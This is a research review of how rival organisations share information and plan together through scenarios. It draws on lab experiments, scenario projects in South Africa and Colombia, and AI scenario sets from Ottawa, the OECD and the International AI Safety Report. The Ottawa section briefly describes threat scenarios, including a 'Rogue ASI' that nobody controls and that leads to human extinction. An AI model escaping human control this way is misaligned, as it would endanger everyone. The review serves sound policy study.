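Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that focal points work well when both players earn the same and fail when there is even a tiny difference. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, give some of their figures. Two players each chose X or Y without talking, and were paid only if they matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives two random players a 64 per cent chance of matching. When one letter paid $5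 to the first player and $6 to the second, and the other letter paid the reverse, 33 per cent of first players and 61 per cent of second players chose X. The chance of a match fell to 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent they would have had by tossing coins.

Parravano and Poulsen tested whether people stop quarrelling over small sums when something serious is at stake. In their experiment, 288 students at a British university each chose once between the letters A and B.

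| Payment for a match | Chance of matching, equal payments | Chance of matching, unequal payments |
|---|---|---|
| About £0.50 each | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 each | 72% | 50% |
| About £15 each | 96% | 50% |

Higher stakes made the obvious answer more attractive when both players received equal payments. When payments were unequal (£15 for one player and £18 for the other, for example), players found no obvious answer at any stake size. Each version had only 48 students, but the difference between equal and unequal payments was large.

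Experiments with letters can't show that a scenario would fail in the same way. The students met once and couldn't talk, and the only reason to choose A was its place in the alphabet. A lab and an agency that have worked on a scenario for months have much more reason to follow it. But the results are evidence against relying on a well-known script, or on the seriousness of an emergency, to settle a question on which the parties' interests differ.

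### What groups talk about

Before a lab, a regulator and a security agency can plan, they need to combine what each knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed that groups can do this badly. They asked 228 psychology students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

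Some groups received complete descriptions. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The experimenters distributed the remaining facts so that B, or either B or C, looked better than A. Together the four students still had all the information and could have pooled it by telling each other what they had read, and the experimenters warned them that others might have facts they lacked.

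Of the 18 groups with complete descriptions, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with scattered facts. Discussion tended to reinforce the error. In the version designed to favour B, 61 per cent of students preferred B before discussion and 75 per cent did afterwards. Students also remembered more good things about the winner after discussion, most of which they had known beforehand.

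Stasser and Titus blamed a statistical effect, together with people's habit of arguing for what they already prefer. The statistical effect can occur even when nobody hides anything or dislikes anyone. Suppose each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all four know is missed only if all four leave it out, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so it comes up 76 per cent of the time.

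Other researchers have repeated the basic result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. It made no difference whether groups talked face to face or through computers. Groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, studied groups of three that had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all their members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

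Everyone in the room has read the shared scenario, so the statistical effect predicts that it will take up a lot of the discussion. If the scenario is about stolen model weights, people will mostly talk about theft. An engineer's odd finding about the lab's monitoring, which the scenario's writers never heard of, will come up only if that engineer mentions it. This is an inference, since none of these experimenters gave a group a scenario to read. A scenario could also bring out information that only one party has, if it includes questions that only that party can answer.

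### What helps groups pool what they know

Some simple steps help groups share more of what only one member knows. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that members mention more of this information if they try to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. Groups also share more when members know about each other's expertise. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups brought up more unshared information when the experimenters had publicly assigned each member an area of expertise. In a joint exercise, the chair could announce at the start that the lab's representative knows the monitoring logs and the agency's representative knows about the thieves, and then ask each of them about their area.

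Knowing each other beforehand also helps, at least when people hold different facts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were best at identifying the culprit. When each person had clues of their own, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best, because they pooled their clues, while strangers tended to just combine their opinions.

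The evidence on dissent is more mixed. Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members started out divided between B and C, but found no such effect. Only 12 per cent of the divided groups chose A, against 24 per cent of groups that mostly favoured B, though the difference could easily be chance. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, later tested the idea on 135 groups of three choosing a job applicant. Groups that agreed on the wrong applicant from the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody had initially favoured the right applicant, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. The later experiment was larger and designed to test this question, so it probably deserves more weight.

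Planners can't always count on real disagreement, so they sometimes appoint somebody to argue the other side. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that having members act as advocates led groups to discuss more information, both shared and unshared. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought could make it harder to carry out the decision. That is a real drawback when the people in the room will have to phone each other in an emergency.

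Stasser and Titus had all their students privately write down a preference before the discussion, but groups whose facts were scattered among members still chose badly. This suggests that separate written answers from a lab and an agency are useful mainly if someone then reads them out, along with the reasons and facts behind them.

Sharing every relevant fact may not be enough, because people tend to discount facts that count against the option they came in with. Psychologists concluded from two experiments on this tendency that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even with complete sharing. So it may be better to collect the facts first and ask for opinions later.

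### How well groupthink stands up

Irving Janis proposed another explanation for bad agreement, groupthink, which official inquiries have since often used. He based the theory largely on case histories of American foreign policy, such as the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. These are weak evidence, because Janis chose most of them knowing how they had ended, and few books are written about cohesive groups that decide well.

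Laboratory tests have supported only part of Janis's groupthink theory. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, compared groups whose leaders pushed their own view early with groups whose leaders invited other views. The groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Group cohesion made no clear difference, although it is central to the theory. Esser (1998) reviewed 25 years of research in *Alive and Well After 25 Years* and also found more support for the effects of leadership than for those of cohesion.

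Laboratory groups like Flowers's cannot reproduce the loyalty of a war cabinet, but most false agreement may not require the close bonds that Irving Janis blamed. The students choosing a president had no such bonds and still converged on the wrong candidate, and in the murder mystery, groups that included acquaintances shared more information. For labs and agencies, Janis's worry about cosy relationships therefore looks less pressing than the worries that everyone has read the same document before the meeting and that the most senior person speaks first.

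### How stories change estimates

Reading or writing a scenario changes what people believe, and there is good evidence that detail makes a story seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. At a conference in 1982, they asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The estimates for both events were roughly three times as high on average, although the two cannot be more likely together than the suspension is alone.

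A good scenario is full of such details. The writers explain who steals the weights, how, and why nobody notices, because otherwise the story would be useless for planning. Each detail makes that exact story less probable but easier to believe.

Philip Tetlock found the same problem with whole sets of scenarios. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists imagined different futures for countries such as Canada and Japan in some detail and judged how probable each was. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this than those who relied on one big theory, although they were usually the better forecasters. Scenario exercises intended to broaden people's thinking may therefore do the most harm to experts who already consider many ideas.

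An organiser can quickly check for this inflation by asking participants for probabilities before and after they read the stories, with a "none of these" category and a requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Most scenario sets leave probabilities out, which hides the inflation without removing it, because planners still have to divide up a budget.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people more or less confident. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for forecasts about strategic issues they had chosen, such as a firm's profit margin, with a range around each. After using scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggests less confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast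 things like the murder rate in Chicago over five decades, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group. The results may conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about the topics they were forecasting.

Neither result contradicts Tetlock's. Someone can widen the range they consider possible and still give each vivid story too much probability.

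### Scenario workshops with real planners

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make such decisions for a living. They ran day-long workshops for a US state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency, each of which wanted advice on infrastructure for the next 30 years. Invited experts, including company executives and government planners, said beforehand which investments they favoured and how sure they were. Each then spent the morning in a group that discussed one scenario and voted on the investments. After lunch the groups compared the results from all the scenarios. Participants answered the same questions after discussing their own group's scenario and again at the end.

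Participants changed many of their judgements, but their average confidence hardly moved. At the port, 70 per cent of individual judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. The state department's results were similar. So the workshops neither reduced overconfidence, as scenario planning is often meant to do, nor increased it.

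A single scenario shifted people's judgements to fit it. Among the judgements at the port that changed after the morning session, 63 per cent of those about investments that suited the scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. Of those about investments that the scenario made look wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. People who were certain at the start changed their judgements about half as often as the average. One workshop may therefore fail to unsettle an organisation's most convinced people.

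After seeing several scenarios, experts at the federal agency favoured more flexible investments. The share of recommendations for committing to specific projects, the least flexible kind of investment, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible kinds rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

No workshop had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so a day of conversation without scenarios might have had similar effects. The researchers used the group's own votes to decide which investments suited a scenario, which makes it hard to separate the scenario's influence from that of the other participants. The 351 pairs of recommendations at the federal agency came from only 27 people, but the statistical test treated the pairs as independent. Everyone answered on the same day, so it is not known whether the changes lasted.

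Even so, these are among the few experiments in which real officials used scenarios on real decisions. They support the suggestion from the last section that a set of scenarios is safer than a single one for building a threat picture. Three organisations that work through one scenario together will probably come to favour the same measures, partly because they all read that scenario.

### Knowing who does what

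The evidence is more encouraging for response roles. Psychologists who study aircrews, military units and other teams use the term "shared mental model" for members' common understanding of a task and each other's part in it. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of shared mental models and related kinds of team knowledge. Teams with more of this knowledge worked together better, were more motivated and performed better. The link with performance remained after controlling for differences in behaviour and motivation.

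In what psychologists call transactive memory, members of a group specialise and each knows who knows what. This may suit labs and agencies better than a common picture of everything. An agency's duty officer doesn't need to understand how a lab monitors its models, but does need the name of the person who does.

The meta-analysis pools correlations, so it can't fully show the direction of influence. Doing well may also lead teams to understand each other better. Most teams in this literature also share an employer and a goal.

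### What the laboratory leaves out

Of the volunteers described here, only the forecasters, Tetlock's specialists and the transport planners were professionals working in their own field. The newest experiments, by Bolander and colleagues and by De Freitas and colleagues, used online workers and students. Laboratory groups may also have an easier task than real ones. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that experimenters usually give groups more information than they would have in real life.

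A student who knew something good about Candidate A kept quiet because the subject didn't come up. An intelligence officer may keep quiet because telling the lab would be a crime, and the lab's engineer because a lawyer is in the room. The remedies above don't address these reasons for silence. Announcing that somebody is the expert on foreign hackers doesn't allow them to share what they know, and it may make everyone else assume the subject is covered.

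The volunteers could also commit themselves, so a baker who chose hot dog buns was certain to make them. But a regulator's representative at an exercise can sincerely agree to a role and then find that the law doesn't allow it, or that the director disagrees. If the participants can't bind their organisations, they may achieve common knowledge only of each other's good intentions.

Labs and agencies deal with each other for years, while the players in most of these experiments met as strangers. That history could make cooperation easier or harder. It gives labs and agencies reasons to keep promises that a one-off game lacks, and the murder mystery experiment suggests that people who know each other share more information. But a lab may be less willing to report a fault early if its last early report ended up in a newspaper.

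## Case studies of rival organisations writing scenarios together

Rivals have written scenarios together in local government, in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in Colombia during its armed conflict and, more recently, in work on AI. Unlike most volunteers in laboratory studies, these participants worked for real organisations and had real grudges. The cases are good evidence that rivals can write scenarios together and of how they experienced it. They are much weaker evidence of what the workshops changed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

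Researchers also tend to publish the cases that went well. In *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, Hodgkinson and Healey call such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because readers learn neither the limits of scenario planning nor how it produces its effects. They recommend studying failures closely.

### Local agencies and their sponsors

Public bodies in the same area have some of the same difficulties as labs and regulators, because they serve the same people but answer to different bosses. *Enhancing foresight between multiple agencies* (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2006) compares two cases in which a local government and its partner organisations looked for good reasons to collaborate on e-government, or online public services. A resident who reports a new address online would like the council, the benefits office and the health service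 all to find out, but each has its own records and budget.

Cairns and colleagues concluded that scenarios can reduce this kind of fragmentation. They think the method works by bringing people from different agencies into a non-adversarial conversation, where they can reach ideas that are new to all of them. This is plausible, because nobody at a workshop about the distant future has to give up part of this year's budget. It also suggests a limit, since the workshop leaves conflicts over current budgets unresolved.

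One of the two cases led to a warning that groups should look critically, and early, at the influence of whoever sponsors or leads the project. Sponsors can have this influence without censoring anyone, because they usually choose the question, the guest list and the facilitator. If a lab paid for an exercise on stolen model weights, the thief would probably be a foreign spy rather than one of the lab's executives. If an intelligence agency paid, the exercise might leave out a scenario in which the agency learns of the theft and tells nobody.

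The warning is probably more reliable than the praise, because people who practise scenario planning have little reason to invent a problem with a sponsor. Kees van der Heijden, one of the five researchers, used to run scenario planning at Shell. In related work, *Exploring e-government futures through the application of scenario planning* (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2004) reported changes in how local officials thought and behaved after work that the researchers had facilitated themselves.

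*Storytelling and the scenario process* (Bowman, MacKay and colleagues, 2013) describes a failed scenario project, the kind of case Hodgkinson and Healey asked for, and compares it with an earlier success. The first project met the organisation's objectives. It used an "inductive" method, which usually means building stories up from events that participants suggest. The second project failed. It used a "deductive" method, which usually means starting from a grid of uncertainties, as in the stolen-weights example. The researchers think the inductive method helped participants make sense of the future through storytelling and the deductive one hindered this. Two projects are too few to settle the question, and participants may simply have been tired of scenarios by the second. Still, a grid is the easiest kind of scenario set to prepare before participants arrive, as the organisers of a Canadian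 workshop on AI later did.

### Mont Fleur, South Africa, 1991–92

In 1990 the South African government released Nelson Mandela and began to negotiate an end to white minority rule. Nobody knew whether the talks would succeed or what a new government would do with power. During 1991 and 1992 a team of 22 people from across the political spectrum held three three-day workshops at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. Their facilitator, Adam Kahane, ran a team at Shell that wrote scenarios about global politics and society. According to a recent article in the Mail & Guardian, those involved included political parties, trade unions, civic and professional bodies, business groups and government departments, and there was public antipathy between some of them.

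The organisers had at first wanted an opposition answer to the scenarios that the establishment was putting out, but the team they ended up with was much broader. According to DNA's *Flight of the Flamingos*, a newspaper column, the first workshop produced thirty stories, which the team cut to nine. Groups then spent the months before the next meeting working out the economic, social, political and international side of each. By the end of the second workshop they had four:

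- **Ostrich.** The white government avoids a negotiated settlement and remains unrepresentative.
- **Lame Duck.** The parties reach a settlement, but the transition is slow and the government is too weak to satisfy anybody.
- **Icarus.** A popular black government takes power quickly, spends more than the country can sustain and crashes the economy.
- **Flight of the Flamingos.** The transition succeeds because the government puts all the building blocks in place and keeps its policies sustainable.

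The four Mont Fleur scenarios for South Africa follow from three yes-or-no questions: whether there is a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable. Each "no" leads to a different bad future. This makes the scenarios easy to remember. They also contain a warning for each side that the other side can see, since the ostrich is the white government and Icarus is the party that expected to replace it.

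The team published the scenarios in a national newspaper in July 1992. According to Reos Partners, Kahane's later firm, members took part in a personal capacity, and the scenarios belonged to the group, not to any institution. A trade unionist could therefore discuss Icarus without committing the union to budget restraint, but it also meant that no organisation had promised anything when the workshops ended.

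A sidebar to Kahane's essay *New Stories Can Generate New Realities*, in The Systems Thinker, credits the scenarios with probably averting a financial disaster by persuading the African National Congress (ANC), which won the 1994 election, to pursue fiscal discipline. Participants certainly remembered the stories. Reos Partners quotes Tito Mboweni, an ANC economist on the team who later became governor of the central bank, still reassuring people years afterwards that "We are not Icarus".

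Mboweni's remark is evidence that people who later ran the economy picked up the image. It's much harder to show that the image changed their policies, partly because Mont Fleur wasn't the only scenario project. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes how Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, led a project in the 1980s that offered the country a "High Road" and a "Low Road". His team released the scenarios widely in 1986, to an enormous response, and Sunter presented them to ANC leaders before the settlement. In the early 1990s the financial companies Nedcor, Old Mutual and Sanlam also sponsored scenarios. ANC leaders could have learned to fear reckless spending from any of these, from foreign lenders, or from watching the Soviet economy collapse. The Mont Fleur participants may also have been unusually open to compromise from the start, since a hardliner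 would have been unlikely to spend nine days with the other side.

Critics on the South African left argued that business used such exercises to talk the liberation movement out of redistribution. If they are right, shared scenarios can produce agreement on the wrong policy. Supporters and critics would then be arguing about economics, which no study of the workshops could settle.

### Destino Colombia, 1997

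Kahane has since become more cautious about what such projects achieve. After 20 years of them, he writes that he doesn't really know which succeeded and which failed. His main example is Colombia.

Manuel José Carvajal, a businessman, read about Mont Fleur in 1995 and wanted something similar for Colombia, where the army, drug traffickers, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries had been fighting for decades. He and Juan Manuel Santos, a journalist turned politician, called a preliminary meeting. A Communist councillor saw a paramilitary leader there and asked Santos whether he was supposed to sit down with a man who had tried to have him killed five times. Santos answered that the invitation was meant to prevent a sixth attempt.

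The scenario team met in 1997 for ten days over four months, at a farm outside Medellín. Guerrillas from the FARC and the ELN, the two main armed groups on the left, took part by speakerphone, three from a maximum-security prison and one from exile in Costa Rica. One of them had asked whether they would have to agree to a ceasefire before taking part. Kahane replied that a scenario process is not a negotiation and that the only condition was a willingness to talk and listen. At first people kept away from the speakerphones, and the guerrillas promised not to kill anyone for anything said in the meetings. Later, participants crowded round the phones during breaks.

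The team agreed on four stories. In "When the Sun Rises We'll See", Colombians let things drift into chaos. In "A Bird in the Hand Is Worth Two in the Bush", the country negotiates a compromise with the guerrillas, and in "Forward March!", the government crushes them by force. In "In Unity Lies Strength", the country changes from the bottom up through mutual respect. "Forward March!" reflected the view of a landowner who said, with the guerrillas listening, that he did not trust them and that the best hope was a harder military campaign. The team could include his view because it was agreeing on what might happen, not on what should.

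They then took the scenarios to the whole country through inserts in the major newspapers, a video on national television and public meetings in the regional capitals. Kahane saw organisations discuss the scenarios but saw no sign that anybody acted on them. The main independent assessment is *Destino Colombia*, a 2006 study by the political scientist Angelika Rettberg at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. Rettberg found that the project had built trust between people with very different lives and politics and had a decisive effect on them personally, but only a minor effect on public policy. She recommended that future projects work on how representative the group is, find partners in national and regional institutions, and arrange follow-up.

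The personal ties may have saved a life. Years later, Kahane heard that the paramilitary leader Carlos Castaño had sent men to kill Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist Party. Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander who had spent an evening at the farm drinking and playing guitar with Caicedo, argued that Castaño couldn't kill him because he and Duque had been on the same team. Castaño called the men off. The story is second-hand, but it describes one person's specific decision, which makes it better evidence than most general testimony about changed attitudes.

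One reason the exercise lacked wider effect was the choice of participants. The organising committee admitted guerrillas and paramilitaries but excluded drug traffickers and anyone from the administration of President Ernesto Samper, whose campaign was thought to have received traffickers' money. Carvajal later considered this a mistake, because the government ignored the results until Samper's term ended. People planning an AI exercise would be similarly tempted to leave out, for example, a lab with a reckless reputation or a regulator that the labs resent. This might make discussions more comfortable, but it could also exclude the only people able to carry out the plan.

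A more favourable reading is that the scenarios anticipated later events and may have shaped them. In 2007 Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane that Colombia was working through the scenarios in order. President Andrés Pastrana had tried to negotiate from 1998 and failed, and Álvaro Uribe, elected in 2002, was now using force. Mockus suspected that some landowners and businesspeople had picked out "Forward March!" and offered it to Uribe's government as a blueprint. Santos, who became president in 2010, called the scenarios prophetic in 2012 and described his government's policies as the beginning of "In Unity Lies Strength".

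But Santos had helped start the project and was now claiming its happiest ending. Scenarios that include drift, negotiation, war and reconciliation will fit almost anything that follows, so a good fit is weak evidence of their influence. Mockus's suspicion is more interesting but unconfirmed. If he is right, the enemies who wrote the scenarios together each left with a story they could use on their own.

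### The Ottawa workshop on AI

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran the event with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. It came closer than the other cases to bringing labs and security agencies together, though the organisers do not list regulators among the attendees. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains how the scenarios came about and what people thought of them.

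They started from three uncertainties about 2030:

- **Capabilities.** AI could stall, reach a plateau, keep improving fast, match people at most or all cognitive work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), or far surpass them (artificial superintelligence, or ASI).
- **Controllability.** People can either control the systems reliably or not.
- **Actors.** There could be many developers at the frontier, two, or one.

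The organisers combined five levels of capability, two of control and three of competition, then selected five scenarios from the 30 combinations. They preferred extreme cases because governments neglect them. They did not include AGI as a separate stage, because a developer who could run many fast copies of such a system would probably reach superintelligence soon afterwards. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are hoping for that.

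| Scenario | Who controls the AI | Main danger | One "necessary bet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies and countries, with systems little better than in 2026 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Remove regulatory obstacles to adopting AI |
| Precarious Precipice | Many, with systems just short of AGI | People automate so many decisions that they gradually lose power | Set joint international limits on automation |
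| Hypercompetition | Two or more rivals, each with its own superintelligence | Catastrophic war | Coordinate the use of superintelligence across countries |
| Hyperpower | One company or government | Permanent tyranny | Prevent a small faction from taking control |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody | Human extinction | Be able to stop anyone building superintelligence until it can be controlled |

A necessary bet is a policy that would be needed mainly in one scenario. A "no regrets" policy would help in most or all scenarios, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list eleven. These include monitoring AI incidents and agreeing protocols for a coordinated emergency response, protecting whistleblowers, hardening computer systems against attack, and keeping copies of important knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. Planners would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the necessary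 bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that AI could change too suddenly for that, and recommend starting on both as soon as possible.

Some of the bets conflict. A government preparing for AI Stall would speed up adoption, while one preparing for the Precarious Precipice would negotiate limits on it. Careful drafting could partly reconcile the two by limiting adoption in nuclear launch systems and encouraging it for reliable office tools. But a group can endorse both lists of bets without deciding what to do when they conflict, and a lab and a security agency would be most likely to disagree about that decision.

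### What participants said, and how far they agreed

Several participants said that such a mixture of people had never discussed these subjects together before. One observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". Others asked for objective milestones to measure, with responses attached to each threshold, which are in effect triggers. They also suggested creating an "AI mission office" in government and designating some labs as critical infrastructure so that they could share information about national security. These are good ideas about response roles, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota report them without saying which official or company should do what.

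Participants discussed two versions of a scenario with a single controllable superintelligence, one in which the United States held it and one in which China did. In the American version, some thought it might solve all the world's problems, while others feared a nuclear strike by a country trying to stop it or a military coup within the United States. Some called the Chinese version "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. When asked what would happen if US politics changed, some said Canada should hope to be on the United States' good side. The technology was the same in both versions, so much of the perceived threat came from whom participants trusted. A workshop in Beijing could have used the same scenarios and reached the opposite conclusions.

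It is hard to tell how far the participants shared any of this. They did not write the scenarios, but received them in a background paper before the workshop. They could comment on a draft of the report, but the final version does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or of their organisations. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers cannot tell from phrases like "some participants" whether the industry people and the intelligence officers agreed. The organisers could have shown this without identifying anyone by asking participants to rank the dangers privately and publishing the average rankings for each kind of organisation.

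The sponsor's influence also matters. The CIGI programme behind the workshop exists to promote international governance of AI's global risks, and it lists international cooperation as the main response to each of the three superintelligence scenarios. This may well be correct, but if an organisation with that aim picks the scenarios, the participants' support for the conclusion is weaker evidence than it would be if they had written the scenarios themselves. People also tend to favour measures that suit the scenario in front of them, as the American transport planners did.

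Another part of the Canadian government, its foresight office Policy Horizons Canada, produced a very different set of scenarios. Its staff facilitated two of the groups in Ottawa. In February 2026 its *Foresight on AI* set out four scenarios, about AI in every public space, AI companions, unreliable systems that nobody answers for, and automation. *Foresight on AI* is mostly about everyday life, so it isn't a rebuttal of the Ottawa set. But a Canadian official who wants to know which AI futures to plan for now has two sets with little in common.

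### Scenario sets for many governments

A common set for dozens of governments might prevent this kind of duplication. The best candidate so far is the work of Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies. It has four scenarios:

- **Progress Stalls.** AI does some tasks that take people hours, but it makes mistakes and needs a lot of help.
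- **Progress Slows.** AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress Continues.** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues score AI in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects. They describe eight variants, including an AI that is very capable but can't keep learning, and one that is good only at digital work. They interviewed nine experts and received comments from delegates from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the UK. The experts mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they had low confidence in this and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues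 assign no probabilities and rule nothing out.

In the same month, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on this work for the second *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders had commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. The report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Labs including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. According to the report, AI progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

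Governments have not endorsed either document. The paper by Hobbs and colleagues carries a notice saying it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The panel gave only technical feedback on the Safety Report, and a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government can therefore nominate an expert, receive the scenarios and still plan for whichever one it chooses.

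The two documents are also less independent than they look. Seven of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed were either the Safety Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, or its senior advisers. An official who finds that the documents agree is therefore mostly seeing the same people agree with themselves. If those people share a mistaken assumption, more countries will adopt it without anyone noticing, much as in the central bank case that Morris, Shin and Tong worked out.

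The scenarios mostly list the disagreements about AI's future without narrowing them, but the list still has some use. A minister who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction has to explain why so many experts couldn't rule it out. The nine scores also give officials a common scale, so two ministries that disagree about "advanced AI" may find that they agree about software and disagree only about robots.

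Events can narrow the range of plausible scenarios if somebody keeps checking the scenarios against them. By late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what the OECD's Progress Slows scenario describes for 2030. At least for software, the two slower scenarios have already lost much of their value as descriptions of the future. Hobbs and colleagues used information only up to October 2025, so planners who rely on the scenarios without updating them would be preparing partly for conditions that have already passed.

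A single government can go further than the OECD. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK's Government Office for Science produced with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, is meant as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". British ministers can require every department to test its plans against that baseline, but no single authority can require the same of a lab in California, a regulator in Brussels and an intelligence agency in Ottawa.

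## Emergency plans and exercises compared with the emergencies that followed

Hospitals, fire services and power companies have worked from shared scenarios for decades, and some of the emergencies they rehearsed have since happened. Investigators can compare the scenario with the event and ask whether people who had rehearsed together responded better. There are few such cases, and because public inquiries tend to examine responses that went badly, the record probably makes exercises look worse than they are.

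### What studies of exercises measure

Hospitals in England must run a communications exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years, according to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020). There is little evidence that these exercises improve the response to real disasters. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, a 2017 review by Elena Skryabina, then at Public Health England, and other colleagues, found that participants typically knew the plans better and felt more confident afterwards, but that very few researchers had followed them into a real emergency. In 2020, Skryabina and colleagues could still cite only a few studies that discussed a real response, and they considered those studies descriptive and lacking in rigour.

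Educators often evaluate training with the Kirkpatrick model, which separates whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation's results improved. Research on exercises mostly covers the first two. For example, *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a pandemic exercise in several countries, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may well be right, but people who have just spent a day with friendly colleagues from other ministries would probably agree even if the exercise had not made them better prepared.

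Some researchers do more than ask participants for their views. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a study that tested participants' knowledge before and after training and scored their skills against a checklist, but observers did the scoring during an exercise, not a real emergency. Newer reviews describe largely similar evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, started from 353 search results and 86 studies from the 2017 review, and found 15 that met its criteria. One of them drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports.

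Researchers aren't entirely to blame, because mass casualty incidents are rare and nobody can schedule one for the month after an exercise.

Two Swedish researchers, Johan Berlin and Eric Carlström, studied whether emergency services work together at accidents and in joint exercises. In *Why Is Collaboration Minimised at the Accident Scene?* (2011), they found that police, fire and ambulance crews at real accidents preferred to work one after another or in parallel, which they attributed to uncertainty, differences between the services and a lack of incentives to work jointly. In *Collaboration Exercises: The Lack of Collaborative Benefits* (2014), they reported much the same weakness in exercises, where each service mostly practised its own routines while the others were nearby. Their later surveys, which again relied on participants' own views, found that people reported learning more from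 exercises with more joint work.

An AI exercise could easily go the same way. The lab's engineers would spend the afternoon finding the fault in their fictional model, the regulator's staff would draft a fictional letter, and everyone would leave satisfied without having worked together. To test cooperation, an organiser has to write a problem that no participating organisation can solve alone.

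### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered officials from about 50 federal, state, local and volunteer organisations in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, Pam had winds of 120 miles an hour and pushed water over the levees into New Orleans. More than a million people left their homes, and over 60,000 died.

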